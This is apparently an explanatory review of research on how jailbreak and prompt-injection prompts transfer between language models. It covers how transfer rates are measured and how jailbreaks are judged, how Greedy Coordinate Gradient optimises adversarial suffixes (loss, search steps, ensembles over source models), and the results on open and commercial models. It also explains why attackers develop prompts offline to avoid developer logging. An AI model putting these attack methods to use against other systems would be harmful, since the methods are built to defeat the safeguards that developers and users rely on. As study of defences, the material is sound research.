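# How attack prompts transfer between language models, and what that is worth to attackers

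## What it means for an attack prompt to transfer

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it or set it up to refuse, such as help with weapons or malicious software. Language models, the programs that companies build chat assistants on, continue a text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Some jailbreaks work on a single model. Others also work on models that the prompt's author never tried, and researchers call this transfer.

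Suppose a public library runs a chat assistant that must not give away the endings of detective novels. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the assistant declines. The reader rewords the question until one version, a jailbreak, gets the assistant to name the murderer. The reader then pastes the same text into a bookshop's assistant, which has the same rule but runs on another company's model. If that assistant also names the murderer, the jailbreak has transferred.

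Transfer also matters for prompt injection, a different attack in which the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent (a model that can browse, send mail or place orders) reads, to make the agent act against its user. For example, a novelist might hide a line in her web page telling any visiting agent to reserve her book. She doesn't know which models her visitors use, so the trick is of little use to her unless it works on several.

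A model's refusals come mostly from safety training. A developer first trains the model to predict the next token over a huge body of text, then trains it further to behave as an assistant. In this second stage, the developer shows the model examples of refusals, or rewards the answers that raters prefer, until the model declines forbidden requests. Many products also add standing instructions and filters that screen inputs and outputs.

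Some developers publish a model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can download and run such an open-weight model, and studies of transfer often use Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. A closed model such as GPT-4 stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders have only black-box access, meaning they can send it text and read the answers. Someone with white-box access can also see the parameters and internal values, and can compute how the output would shift if a given token of the prompt changed. Automated searches use that information to build adversarial suffixes, short and usually nonsensical strings that prevent a refusal when the attacker appends them to a request.

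An attacker who lacks white-box access to one model can have it on another. The attacker develops a prompt on the source model, or surrogate, and then uses it against the target model. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, call a jailbreak transferable if success on the source implies success on the target. Real prompts rarely meet this definition, so studies report how often they transfer.

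### Three rates from one experiment

The most common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested requests on which an attack produces the forbidden result. ASR is simple to compute but easy to misread. Suppose a researcher develops one jailbreak on model A and tries it with 100 forbidden requests on both A and model B. The researcher also sends B the same 100 requests without the jailbreak. The numbers below are invented.

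| Result on model A (source) | Requests | B answers the bare request | B answers with the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak succeeds | 40 | 15 | 24 |
| Jailbreak fails | 60 | 3 | 6 |
| All requests | 100 | 18 | 30 |

The attack success rate (ASR) on the target, B, is 30%. But B answered 18 of the 100 requests without any attack, so the jailbreak raised the rate by only 12 percentage points. Of the 40 requests on which the jailbreak worked on the source, A, 24 also worked on B, which is 60%. A paper could report 30%, 12 points or 60% as transfer, and the arithmetic would be correct. In strict usage, the transfer rate is the 60%, the share of source successes that also succeed on the target.

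An attacker who tests every prompt on the source model and sends out only those that worked there needs the 60% figure. Somebody who wants to know what the jailbreak itself contributed also needs the results for the bare requests. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, report the rise in ASR over the bare requests because some models have a high ASR before anyone attacks them. They set negative differences to zero, which can only raise their averages. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, address the same problem in their transfer plots by dropping every request that succeeds without a suffix. In the invented table, that filter removes 15 of the 40 source successes and 15 of the 24 repeats (assuming B still answers those requests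 when the jailbreak is attached), so the transfer rate falls from 60% to 9 in 25, or 36%.

The share is unreliable when its denominator is very small. When Meade and colleagues optimised suffixes on Llama 2 13B Chat and tested them on that same model, the ASR rose by 4 points on average. With 25 test requests, that is one request, which is too few to base a percentage on. The share also depends on which model the suffixes come from and which they are tested on. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from a Llama model transferred better to a less strictly trained Qwen model than Qwen's did to Llama, so a single number for "transfer between Llama and Qwen" would mislead.

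When a prompt fails on a closed model, the reason is unclear however transfer is calculated. The model may be robust, a filter may have caught the prompt, or the developer may have patched that specific attack. Meade and colleagues give this ambiguity as their reason for putting their GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results in an appendix and drawing their conclusions from open models.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

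All of these rates depend on how a study defines success. Early studies counted an answer as a jailbreak if it did not open with a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry." Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls this a weak proxy, because an answer can avoid refusing and still contain nothing useful. For example, the library's assistant might respond with two paragraphs on the history of detective fiction that never name the murderer.

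The alternative is a judge, usually a second language model that reads the request and the answer and grades them. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) found that existing evaluation methods considerably overstated success compared with human judgement. They explained that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, so its answers are often poor. Their own judge gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer on how specific and convincing it is. If two models both ramble harmlessly, a phrase list wrongly records both a success on the source model and a successful transfer.

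Model judges differ in which answers they count as successful attacks. Mu ran six of them on the same human-labelled answers. One of the two test sets holds 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, none of them an outright refusal, of which people had marked 73 as real successes. The judge from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, asks a model for a single overall verdict. Its published scores on these answers (85.5% accuracy, 64.7% precision) imply that it flagged about 85 answers, was wrong on about 30 of them and missed about 18 real successes. The resulting ASR would be 26%, close to the true 22%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. They may not cancel in a transfer rate, which depends on which prompts the judge flags. The best performer, JADES, splits each request into weighted sub-questions and was wrong on about 10 of the roughly 77 answers it flagged.

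Mu's ranking is uncertain because each test set came from a team that had also proposed one of the judges, JADES included, and because Mu ran the prompted judges on one shared model that their designers had not chosen. Ball and colleagues used the JailbreakBench instructions with a different model, and its judgments agreed with people's on 98.65% of a sample they checked by hand. Both results can be right, since suffix attacks on small models may produce answers that are easier to classify than the ambiguous ones in Mu's set.

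Sampling is the other source of noise. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. Angell and colleagues note that two 2023 versions of GPT-4 gave varying answers even on the setting meant to remove randomness. If a prompt draws a forbidden answer one time in ten, a study that samples one answer will usually record a failure, while a study that samples ten and counts any success will record a success about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

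Angell and colleagues therefore sample ten answers per prompt. The mean of the judge's scores, which they call jailbreak strength, estimates how thoroughly the prompt disables the safeguards. The maximum, which they call jailbreak success, measures the worst the model will do and is more relevant to an attacker who can retry. They then measure transfer by how well strength on the source predicts success on the target. Their statistic is the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the target had higher strength on the source than a prompt that failed on the target; guessing would give 0.5. This is not a transfer rate in any of the senses above, because it can be high even if few prompts succeed on the target.

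Meade and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, kept one answer per prompt, and stopped it at 64 tokens, whereas Angell and colleagues allowed 384. Because their methods differed, the percentages in the two papers aren't comparable.

### Image classifiers and the word "universal"

Researchers first observed transfer in programs that label images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made networks mislabel pictures by altering them too slightly for a person to notice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples and tested those made for one network on others. On handwritten digits, examples made for one small network fooled a slightly larger one 6.6% of the time, and examples made for the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. Stronger random noise fooled neither. Between two linear classifiers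 that differed in one training setting, the rate was 87.1% in one direction and 11.7% in the other. The 11.7% is barely above the 10% of unaltered digits that the classifier already mislabeled, so transfer rates need to be compared with a baseline error rate.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, queried classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google 800 times each, trained a simple substitute model on the answers, and used it to craft inputs that Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, took 100 photographs that five large networks all labelled correctly. Images crafted to cause any error on one network fooled another in 61% to 95% of cases. Images crafted to force one chosen wrong label almost never produced that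 label on another network unless they were optimised against several networks at once. These jointly optimised images also fooled a commercial service whose model and training data the researchers did not know. A jailbreak seems closer to the harder task of forcing a chosen label, because the attacker wants a particular kind of answer, not just any mistake.

Research on image classifiers has used the word "universal" in different senses. When Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "somewhat universal", they meant that the examples worked across networks and training sets. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) used the term for a single pattern that causes one network to mislabel most images. They called a pattern "doubly universal" if it also worked on other networks. The pattern they computed for the network VGG-19 changed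 the label of 77.8% of images on that network and at least 53% on each of five others. For language models, it is clearer to call an attack universal if it works on many different requests, and to say that it transfers if it works on many models. Usage still varies, though. Ball and colleagues use "intra-model transfer" for cases where a suffix built for one request works on another request to the same model.

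Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for transfer in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that networks behave almost linearly, so thousands of tiny changes to an input, each aligned with the network's weights, add up to a large one. Networks that learn the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that fools one should fool the rest. Later evidence has been mixed. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reported that attacks transferred worse from substitute models whose gradients agreed less with the target's, which fits this explanation. But Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different large networks are orthogonal, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are unusually non-linear in exactly the adversarial directions.

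A second account attributes transfer to decision boundaries, the surfaces where a classifier switches from one label to another. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured these boundaries and found that those of two models usually lie closer to each other than to the image, so a change large enough to cross one tends to cross both. For one pair of digit classifiers, they counted on average 44 independent directions that fooled the source model, 25 of which also fooled the target. A third account, which *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) credits to Ilyas and colleagues, holds that models trained for the same task learn the same fragile features of the data. Transfer can still fail, even between models where it is common. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of the digit data on which adversarial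 examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, though they usually do between such models.

### Why attackers care

When an attacker works directly on a closed model, every attempt passes through the developer's servers, where the developer can log it, slow it down, close the account and train the next version against whatever worked. On a downloaded model, the attacker can search for weeks, try a million variants and throw away the failures without anyone else knowing. This is offline development, in which the attacker searches on their own copy of a model and sends no queries to the target. The target's developer doesn't see the finished prompt until somebody uses it, at the earliest.

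An attacker who relies on transfer gives up certainty. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) explains that, for images, an attacker who trains a model on his own data depends partly on luck, whereas one who trains it to mimic the target can raise his success rate with more effort. Mimicry requires querying the target, as with the 800 queries sent to Amazon and to Google, which makes the attack less secret. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) applies the geometry of Tramèr and colleagues to developers' security testing and concludes that full coverage may be infeasible, because a tester would have to find every region of attacks that the product shares with any model an attacker might use as a surrogate.

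## Machine-optimised suffixes and how far they carry

Offline development needs a search that can run for hours without a person thinking up each new prompt. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that finds adversarial suffixes. They also reported that suffixes made on small open models worked on ChatGPT and other commercial assistants. Researchers have since tested this transfer and reported success rates from 0% to 99%.

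### What the search optimises

GCG looks for a suffix that makes the model open its reply by agreeing and repeating the request. The library's assistant, for example, might begin "Sure, here is the name of the murderer". A model that starts this way usually goes on to answer. Zou and colleagues chose this goal over a fixed harmful text because any request has many possible answers, and the attacker doesn't know which one the model is most likely to give. The opening has to repeat the request because a search that rewarded only the word "Sure" might settle on a suffix that changes the subject, for instance by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke.

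The search needs a number to push down. For a request with its suffix, x, and the agreeing opening, y, that number is the loss

L(x) = −log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model continues x with exactly y. If the model gives the opening a one-in-a-million chance, the loss is 13.8. At one in two it is 0.69.

Lowering the loss is hard because text comes in whole tokens, and nobody can alter a word by one per cent the way one can alter a pixel. A suffix in the standard setting has 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 (the size of Llama 2's), there are 640,000 ways to change just one of them. GCG narrows these down with the gradient, a calculation that runs backwards through the model and estimates how much each possible replacement would change the loss. The estimates are rough, so GCG draws a few hundred candidates from the most promising replacements, computes their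 true losses by running the model, keeps the best and repeats, typically for 500 steps. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, tried replacements at only one position per step, whereas GCG considers every position. When the task was to make Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, output exact harmful strings, AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% of them and GCG on 88%. (The number in such names counts parameters in billions.)

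Both calculations require white-box access. The gradient depends on the model's parameters, and the loss depends on the probability the model gives to text the attacker chooses, a probability that chat products do not display. The usefulness of a GCG suffix against a closed model therefore depends on how well it transfers.

GCG makes one suffix work on many requests by adding up the losses over 25 requests, bringing in each new request once the suffix works on the earlier ones. To make the suffix work on many models, it also adds up the losses over several source models. As with the jointly optimised images of the previous section, the hope is that the result will also work on the target. A string that exploits an oddity of one model doesn't lower the losses of the others, so the sum steers the search towards weaknesses that the source models share, though the target may not have them. The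 source models must also split text into the same tokens, because otherwise their gradients can't be added. Meade and colleagues could not combine Gemma or Starling with Llama 2 for this reason.

On the source model, a single suffix made this way can work on most requests. Zou and colleagues optimised one on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98 of them with Vicuna 7B and on 84 with Llama 2 7B Chat.

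Reported running times depend on how many source models and steps the search uses. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, needed about 12 hours on two A100 graphics processors for 500 steps with four source models and 25 requests. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, took 6 hours to find one universal suffix on Llama 2 7B Chat. They took 122 hours to make 100 suffixes, each tailored to a single request, or about 73 minutes per suffix. Meade and colleagues ran searches for up to 24 hours, averaging about 1,730 steps, and thought this was more computation than an average attacker would have.

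### The 2023 result

For the transfer test, Zou and colleagues made three universal suffixes. They optimised two on Vicuna 7B and 13B from different random starts, and the third on those models plus Guanaco 7B and 13B. They then sent 388 new requests to the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two Claude models from Anthropic, and Google's PaLM 2. The attack success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

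| What the researchers sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request plus a plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
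| At least one of the suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

People usually quote the paper's headline success rates of 87.9% for GPT-3.5, 53.6% for GPT-4, 66% for PaLM 2 and 2.1% for Claude 2. The first two come from the running text, and the results table has the slightly lower values shown here. All four are ensemble results (the table's last row), which count a request as a success if any of four prompts worked (the three suffixes and the joined one). For PaLM 2, the researchers also sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted any success, which allowed up to 32 attempts per request. A single suffix succeeded on 34% to 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 29% to 35% of those to GPT-4, where 8% had succeeded with no attack.

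These are attack success rates on the target, but they should be close to strict transfer rates, which count only the requests that succeeded on the source. If a suffix works on 98% of requests on its source, the two measures can differ by only a point or two.

During the optimisation run on four source models, transfer to the commercial models rose for the first half of the steps and then declined, even though the loss kept falling slightly. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the suffix was adapting to peculiarities of its source models. Longer suffixes could also reduce transfer, because GPT-4 often failed to understand a request with the joined suffix and asked what the user meant.

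GPT-3.5 seems to have been an easy target anyway. One of the researchers spent at most 30 seconds rewording each request that had resisted the suffixes, and got nearly all of them through. The researchers also suspected that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers had helped the suffixes work on GPT-3.5. The 2.1% success rate on Claude 2 amounts to about eight of 388 requests. Zou and colleagues informed the companies before publishing and expected their published examples to stop working, so anyone who later tries those strings on a commercial product is partly testing the company's fix.

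### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues tested transfer on 13 open models, which no developer could patch during the study. Six of them, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had been trained by preference optimisation, which uses raters' preferences between answers. The other seven, including Vicuna, Guanaco, Koala and MPT, had not received this kind of safety training and had mostly learned by imitating example conversations.

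The researchers reused the three sets of source models that had done best in 2023: Vicuna 7B alone, Vicuna 7B and 13B, and both Vicuna models with Guanaco 7B and 13B. For each set, they optimised three suffixes on 25 requests and tested them on the same 25, so unfamiliar requests can't explain a failure. They replaced the list of refusal phrases with a stricter judge, Llama-Guard, which was built to classify harmful text. They also graded 256 answers by hand, and Llama-Guard's agreement with those grades had a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Llama-Guard does not check whether an answer is relevant to the request, so it can count a toxic but useless reply as a success.

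On all six preference-optimised models, the average rise in ASR was close to zero for each of the three source sets. Each set had three suffixes and negative values were set to zero, so the best suffix in a set can have raised ASR by at most three times the average, which is still small.

Results on the other models were mixed. Suffixes from the Vicuna-only sets worked on Guanaco 7B and Koala 7B, and two of the three sets had some success on MPT 7B. OpenChat 3.5 7B resisted, although it had no preference optimisation for safety, and the Guanaco models sometimes did too. BEAST, an automated attack that needs no gradients, and AutoDAN, which generates readable prompts by repeated mutation and selection, transferred just as unevenly from Vicuna and did particularly poorly on the preference-optimised models. Meade and colleagues had trouble matching the published figures for these two attacks.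 AutoDAN's published success rate on Vicuna 7B, its source model, was 98%, but they measured 47%. For transfer from Vicuna to Guanaco 7B, they measured 97%, against a published 71%. Since two teams can differ this much when running the same attack on the same models, a ten-point gap between methods in different papers means very little.

To check whether Vicuna was the wrong source for strict targets, the researchers optimised suffixes on the six preference-optimised models, first on each model alone and then on pairs from the same family. None of these nine sets transferred consistently. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 7B Chat failed on Llama 2 13B Chat, and vice versa, although the two models share a developer, design and training method.

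The failure of suffixes to transfer between the two Llama models is partly a failure of the search that produced them. The suffixes optimised on the 13B model barely worked on that model, and two of the three optimised on both Llama 2 models at once drew no harmful answer from either. An attacker ends up without a working prompt whether the search or the transfer fails, but a suffix that never worked on the model it was optimised on is no evidence about whether two models share weaknesses.

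GCG also broke the models trained by imitation faster than the preference-optimised ones. After 100 steps, suffixes had raised the ASR by 40 points or more on most of the models trained by imitation, but had not raised it at all on Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling 7B beta. Some of the models that broke quickly had looked safe when given ordinary harmful requests. Saferpaca 7B, a model fine-tuned on general instructions plus 2,000 safety examples, refused such requests almost as reliably as the preference-optimised models did. When Meade and colleagues pooled suffixes from 21 source sets and picked the best set for each target, Saferpaca and Koala were highly vulnerable to transfer, while Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling 7B beta were almost unaffected.

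The study shows which models resisted, but it doesn't establish that preference optimisation was the reason. Llama 2 and Gemma also differ from Vicuna in other ways, such as the amount of safety data and the human testing before release. One of the researchers' own tests also counts against preference optimisation as the explanation. They trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama on the same data, one by imitation and one by preference optimisation, and GCG broke both equally fast. They suspect that the model was too small, or that there was too little data, for the training to work properly.

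### How both findings can be true

Meade and colleagues then repeated part of the 2023 experiment with its original methods. They used the four source models, 25 requests drawn at random from the original collection, 500 steps, 388 new requests and the phrase list, and they reported the best of three suffixes. Their results for Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT were close to those of Zou and colleagues, but they saw no transfer on Llama 2 7B Chat. Zou and colleagues had shown a successful attack on Llama 2 but, as Meade and colleagues point out, had given no transfer figures for it. In a separate test, also with the phrase list, suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5 as in 2023 but did little on GPT-4.

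So the 2023 numbers were not a mistake, at least for the models the replication covered. Meade and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of targets. Zou and colleagues tested mostly open models that are easy to break, plus GPT-3.5, and found transfer nearly everywhere. The same method fails on all six of the strict open models added to the test. The GPT-4 discrepancy remains unexplained, since OpenAI may have changed the model or its filters in the meantime.

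The two papers also answer different questions. Zou and colleagues showed that transferable suffixes exist. As of mid-2023, someone with a handful of suffixes optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco could break GPT-3.5 on most requests and GPT-4 on about half. Their result does not support the belief that followed, that a suffix which breaks one safety-trained model will probably break the next. Meade and colleagues showed that running GCG a few times does not reliably produce a suffix that works on most other models. They explicitly do not claim that no suffix can transfer to strict models. An attacker with a large budget could still search for a rare one, which a few dozen runs would easily miss.

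### What stricter counting does to the numbers

Zhang and colleagues had noticed the weakness in 2023, while comparing GCG with their own attack. They followed the original method with the same four source models, kept the suffix with the lowest loss, and tried it on 520 requests. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful. The attack success rate was 77% on Vicuna 7B, one of the source models, and 21%, 50% and 41% on three other open models. They concluded that GCG is "NOT strongly transferrable".

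The researchers also scored the same answers with the phrase list, which would have supported the opposite conclusion. It gave 73% on Vicuna and 63%, 95% and 95% on the other three, so the suffix appeared to work better on two unfamiliar models than on its own source. In one example, words related to programming tutorials in the suffix led the model Marcoroni 7B to answer a request for a hacking script with a harmless practice program, which the phrase list counted as a success. The harm figures also have problems, because the researchers tested only one suffix, gave no rates for bare requests, and used Marcoroni 7B as both a target and the judge. But a plain instruction to begin by agreeing beat the suffix on three of the four models, including Vicuna, which suggests that 12 hours of computation achieved rather little.

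The GPT-3.5 result was also lower under stricter judging. Liao and Sun optimised a universal GCG suffix on the same Vicuna and Guanaco models and judged the answers with a phrase list and three model judges, then checked the flagged answers by hand. The suffix succeeded on three of 50 requests (6%) with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, six (12%) with the January 2024 version and none with GPT-4. In the original paper, the single suffix from the same four models had scored 47% on GPT-3.5 and 29% on GPT-4. The judges, the model versions and the requests all differed between the two studies, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the drop.

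Liao and Sun then changed only the number of suffixes tried per request. GCG normally returns just the suffix with the lowest loss. They kept 140 suffixes from the same search and counted a request as broken if any of them worked, which raised the rates to 28%, 56% and 2%. They also trained a language model, AmpleGCG, to write new suffixes for any request. With 200 of these per request, the rates were 74%, 92% and 6%.

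### Why the lowest loss is a poor guide

The suffix with the lowest loss often fails, even on the model it was optimised against. Liao and Sun traced some of these failures to the first word of the reply. The loss is summed over the whole opening in which the model agrees to the request, so it can be low even when the first token is unlikely. The model then starts with "Sorry" and continues from there. For Llama 2 7B Chat, choosing the lowest-loss suffix for each of 30 requests gave an attack success rate of 20%, while trying every candidate from the search gave 77%.

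Loss is also a poor predictor of how many other requests a suffix will work on. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for one request, and combined each suffix with 741 harmful requests, giving nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on at least some requests they were not made for, but their strength varied widely. Ball and colleagues found suffixes that failed on their own request but succeeded on others. They link how widely a suffix works to its effect on the model's internal signal for refusal.

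Over-optimisation could explain part of this. *AnchorRep* (2026), a paper about a defence, applied suffixes made for one request on Mistral 7B to 29 other requests. The most widely effective suffix worked on 27 of them (93%), although its loss was higher than that of suffixes that had counted as successful on their own requests. Suffixes from only ten steps of search, which took seconds, still worked on 30% of other requests. The proposed explanation is that long optimisation fits the suffix to the exact wording of its own request, while a rougher suffix exploits something more general. Zou and colleagues had seen a similar decline in transfer between models, but the Mistral results cover only one model, so they don't show that a suffix which generalises across requests will also generalise across models.

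It is also unclear which source model an attacker should choose. The asymmetry that Ball and colleagues found between Llama and Qwen favours the stricter model, and *Snare* (2026), which introduces a defensive adapter called TrapSuffix, found that suffixes from Llama 3 8B transferred best to other architectures. But strict models made poor sources in the nine source sets of Meade and colleagues. These results may differ because most searches on strict models fail, but the few suffixes that succeed are strong. Strict models would then look like worse sources in an average over all runs than in a sample of working suffixes. No study here tests this explanation directly.

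### Suffixes against the models of 2025

A GCG suffix made on one company's open model almost never works on another company's commercial models of 2025. The clearest measurement comes from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which used GCG on Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B to optimise prompt injections (hidden instructions for AI agents) and tested them on seven other models, without further optimisation, using 20 task pairs. On larger Qwen3 models, the ASR was roughly 22% to 36%. It was 24% to 30% on the largest, Qwen3-235B, and about 22% on that model's extended-reasoning version. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was below 2% for both single-task and universal suffixes. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 1.9% for single-task suffixes but 7.7% for universal ones.

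Suffixes transferred within the Qwen family but not between the two Llama 2 models. Two differences may explain this. GCG could break the source model Qwen3-4B but mostly could not break Llama 2 13B, and the Qwen attack was meant to make an agent follow a planted instruction, while the Llama attack was meant to make a chatbot give up a refusal. The Qwen result does show that size alone offers little protection, since a suffix from a 4-billion-parameter model still worked about a quarter of the time on a related model nearly sixty times larger.

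Improved versions of GCG follow the same pattern on chat models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) compared GCG with two refinements, each optimised on Vicuna 7B for 500 steps. The best reached an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but all three methods had low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. The test set included the 25 requests used for optimisation, so the reported rates are, if anything, too high. Three years after GCG, suffix papers still report their best results on GPT-3.5, and a high rate there is weak evidence that an attack will work on newer models.

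The target model's generation matters for other attacks too. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) tested several existing attacks on two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They succeeded on 4% to 43% of requests on GPT-4.1, and all scored zero on GPT-5. The paper's new method reached 19% on GPT-5. The comparison mixes different kinds of attack, so it can't show whether suffixes specifically became weaker, but it shows that a transfer figure can be misleading once the target has been replaced.

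*SlotGCG* (2026) reports the main contrary result. Its method places the optimised tokens at several points in the request instead of only at the end. The researchers optimised one universal set of tokens on Vicuna 7B, using 50 requests, and tested it on the 388 requests from 2023. It reportedly transferred to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others, at rates comparable to or above those in the original GCG paper. If this holds up, the position of the tokens may matter more than earlier work assumed. But the result is hard to reconcile with the low rates that *TAO-Attack* found from the same source model on models of similar age. An independent replication with a strict judge would be more useful than another variant of the method.

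Generators, which write many suffixes instead of one, currently have the highest success rates. *SALSA* (2026) trained one on suffixes from Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and reached 99% on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 100 suffixes per request. An improved version of AmpleGCG reached 98% on the same model under the same conditions, and 22% on GPT-4o. These percentages aren't comparable with single-suffix rates. If the attempts were independent, a 4.5% chance per suffix would be enough to reach 99% in 100 tries, and a chance of about one in 400 would be enough to reach 22%. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts also loses much of the secrecy of offline development.

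None of these studies tested a commercial model released in 2026. The most recent targets, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were released in the second half of 2025. The best available estimate is that a single suffix optimised on an unrelated open model succeeds against them less than 2% of the time.

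## Why different models fail on the same prompts

In 2023, a nonsense string optimised on Vicuna jailbroke GPT-3.5, whose parameters OpenAI had not released, but strings made the same way failed on Llama 2. Researchers have two main explanations for why a prompt can work on a model it was not developed on, and only one of them suggests that developers could prevent this through training.

Some researchers blame safety training. A developer teaches a model to refuse using a limited set of harmful requests, and the model may not recognise the same request when it is phrased as a role-play, written in a rare language or padded with meaningless text. Developers use similar examples and methods, so their models have similar gaps. On this view, jailbreaks exploit accidental gaps in refusal training, which broader training should close.

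Others think models fail on the same prompts because they are trained on much the same text and so learn to encode it in much the same way. They think a jailbreak exploits something in that shared encoding. This resembles the explanation that adversarial images transfer between networks because the networks learn the same fragile features. If the shared encoding is the cause, two companies' models would share weaknesses even if the companies taught them to refuse in quite different ways.

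If gaps in safety training fully explain why jailbreaks transfer, it shouldn't matter how similarly two models process harmless text, such as a request for a cake recipe. But if the common encoding is the cause, models that process harmless text similarly should tend to fail on the same jailbreaks. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) use this second prediction to argue for the common encoding in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the revised version of their 2025 paper.

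### Measuring how alike two models are

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. After each layer it holds a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every token. This list is the model's representation of the token at that layer. The last token's list can stand for the whole prompt, because it also depends on all the text before it. Comparing two models' lists number by number doesn't work, because the lists may differ in length and the 17th number in one model has no particular connection to the 17th in another.

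Angell and colleagues therefore compare which prompts each model places close together. They run 10,000 harmless instructions through a model and record the last token's representation four-fifths of the way up the stack. For each instruction, they find the 100 others whose representations lie nearest in ordinary straight-line distance, and they call the full set of these links G. The similarity of models A and B is then

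m(A, B) = |G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B|,

the number of links that both models have, divided by the number that at least one of them has. Here is an invented case with four prompts and one neighbour each.

| Prompt | Nearest prompt in model A | Nearest prompt in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a detective novel | Recommend a romance | Recommend a romance |
| Recommend a romance | Recommend a detective novel | Recommend a detective novel |
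| When do you open on Sunday? | How do I renew my card? | Recommend a detective novel |
| How do I renew my card? | When do you open on Sunday? | When do you open on Sunday? |

The models share three links and have five different links between them, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

In the real data, similarity between models ranged from about 0.15 to about 0.6. With 100 neighbours per prompt, two models share roughly 26 neighbours at 0.15 and 75 at 0.6. Models that chose neighbours at random would share about one, so even the least similar pair overlaps far more than it would by chance.

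The researchers used harmless instructions so that the models' refusals could not influence the measure. They chose the four-fifths depth because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the correlation look a little stronger than it would at an arbitrary depth.

### What 380 pairs of models show

The other half of the study uses jailbreak strength and jailbreak success, the mean and the maximum of a judge's scores for ten answers. If J(p, rⱼ) is the score, from 0 to 1, of answer rⱼ to the original request p, then for a jailbreak p̃ on model M,

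strength: μ(p̃, M) = (1/10) Σ J(p, rⱼ)

success: δ(p̃, M) = max J(p, rⱼ), which counts as a break if it reaches 0.5.

Suppose the library's assistant refuses eight times out of ten and reveals the murderer twice, scoring 0.8 each time. The strength is only 0.16, but the prompt counts as a break. If all ten answers give only vague hints that score 0.4, the strength is 0.4, but the prompt doesn't count as a break.

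Angell and colleagues combined 33 jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts. They tested these on 20 open models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters, and collected about two million answers. They measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. Across pairs of models, the score ranged from about 0.4 to about 0.9, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

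Attack prompts never transferred weakly between very similar models, but they also transferred well between some dissimilar pairs. High similarity therefore seems sufficient but not necessary for transfer. In a recorded talk, Angell (2026) said only that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer.

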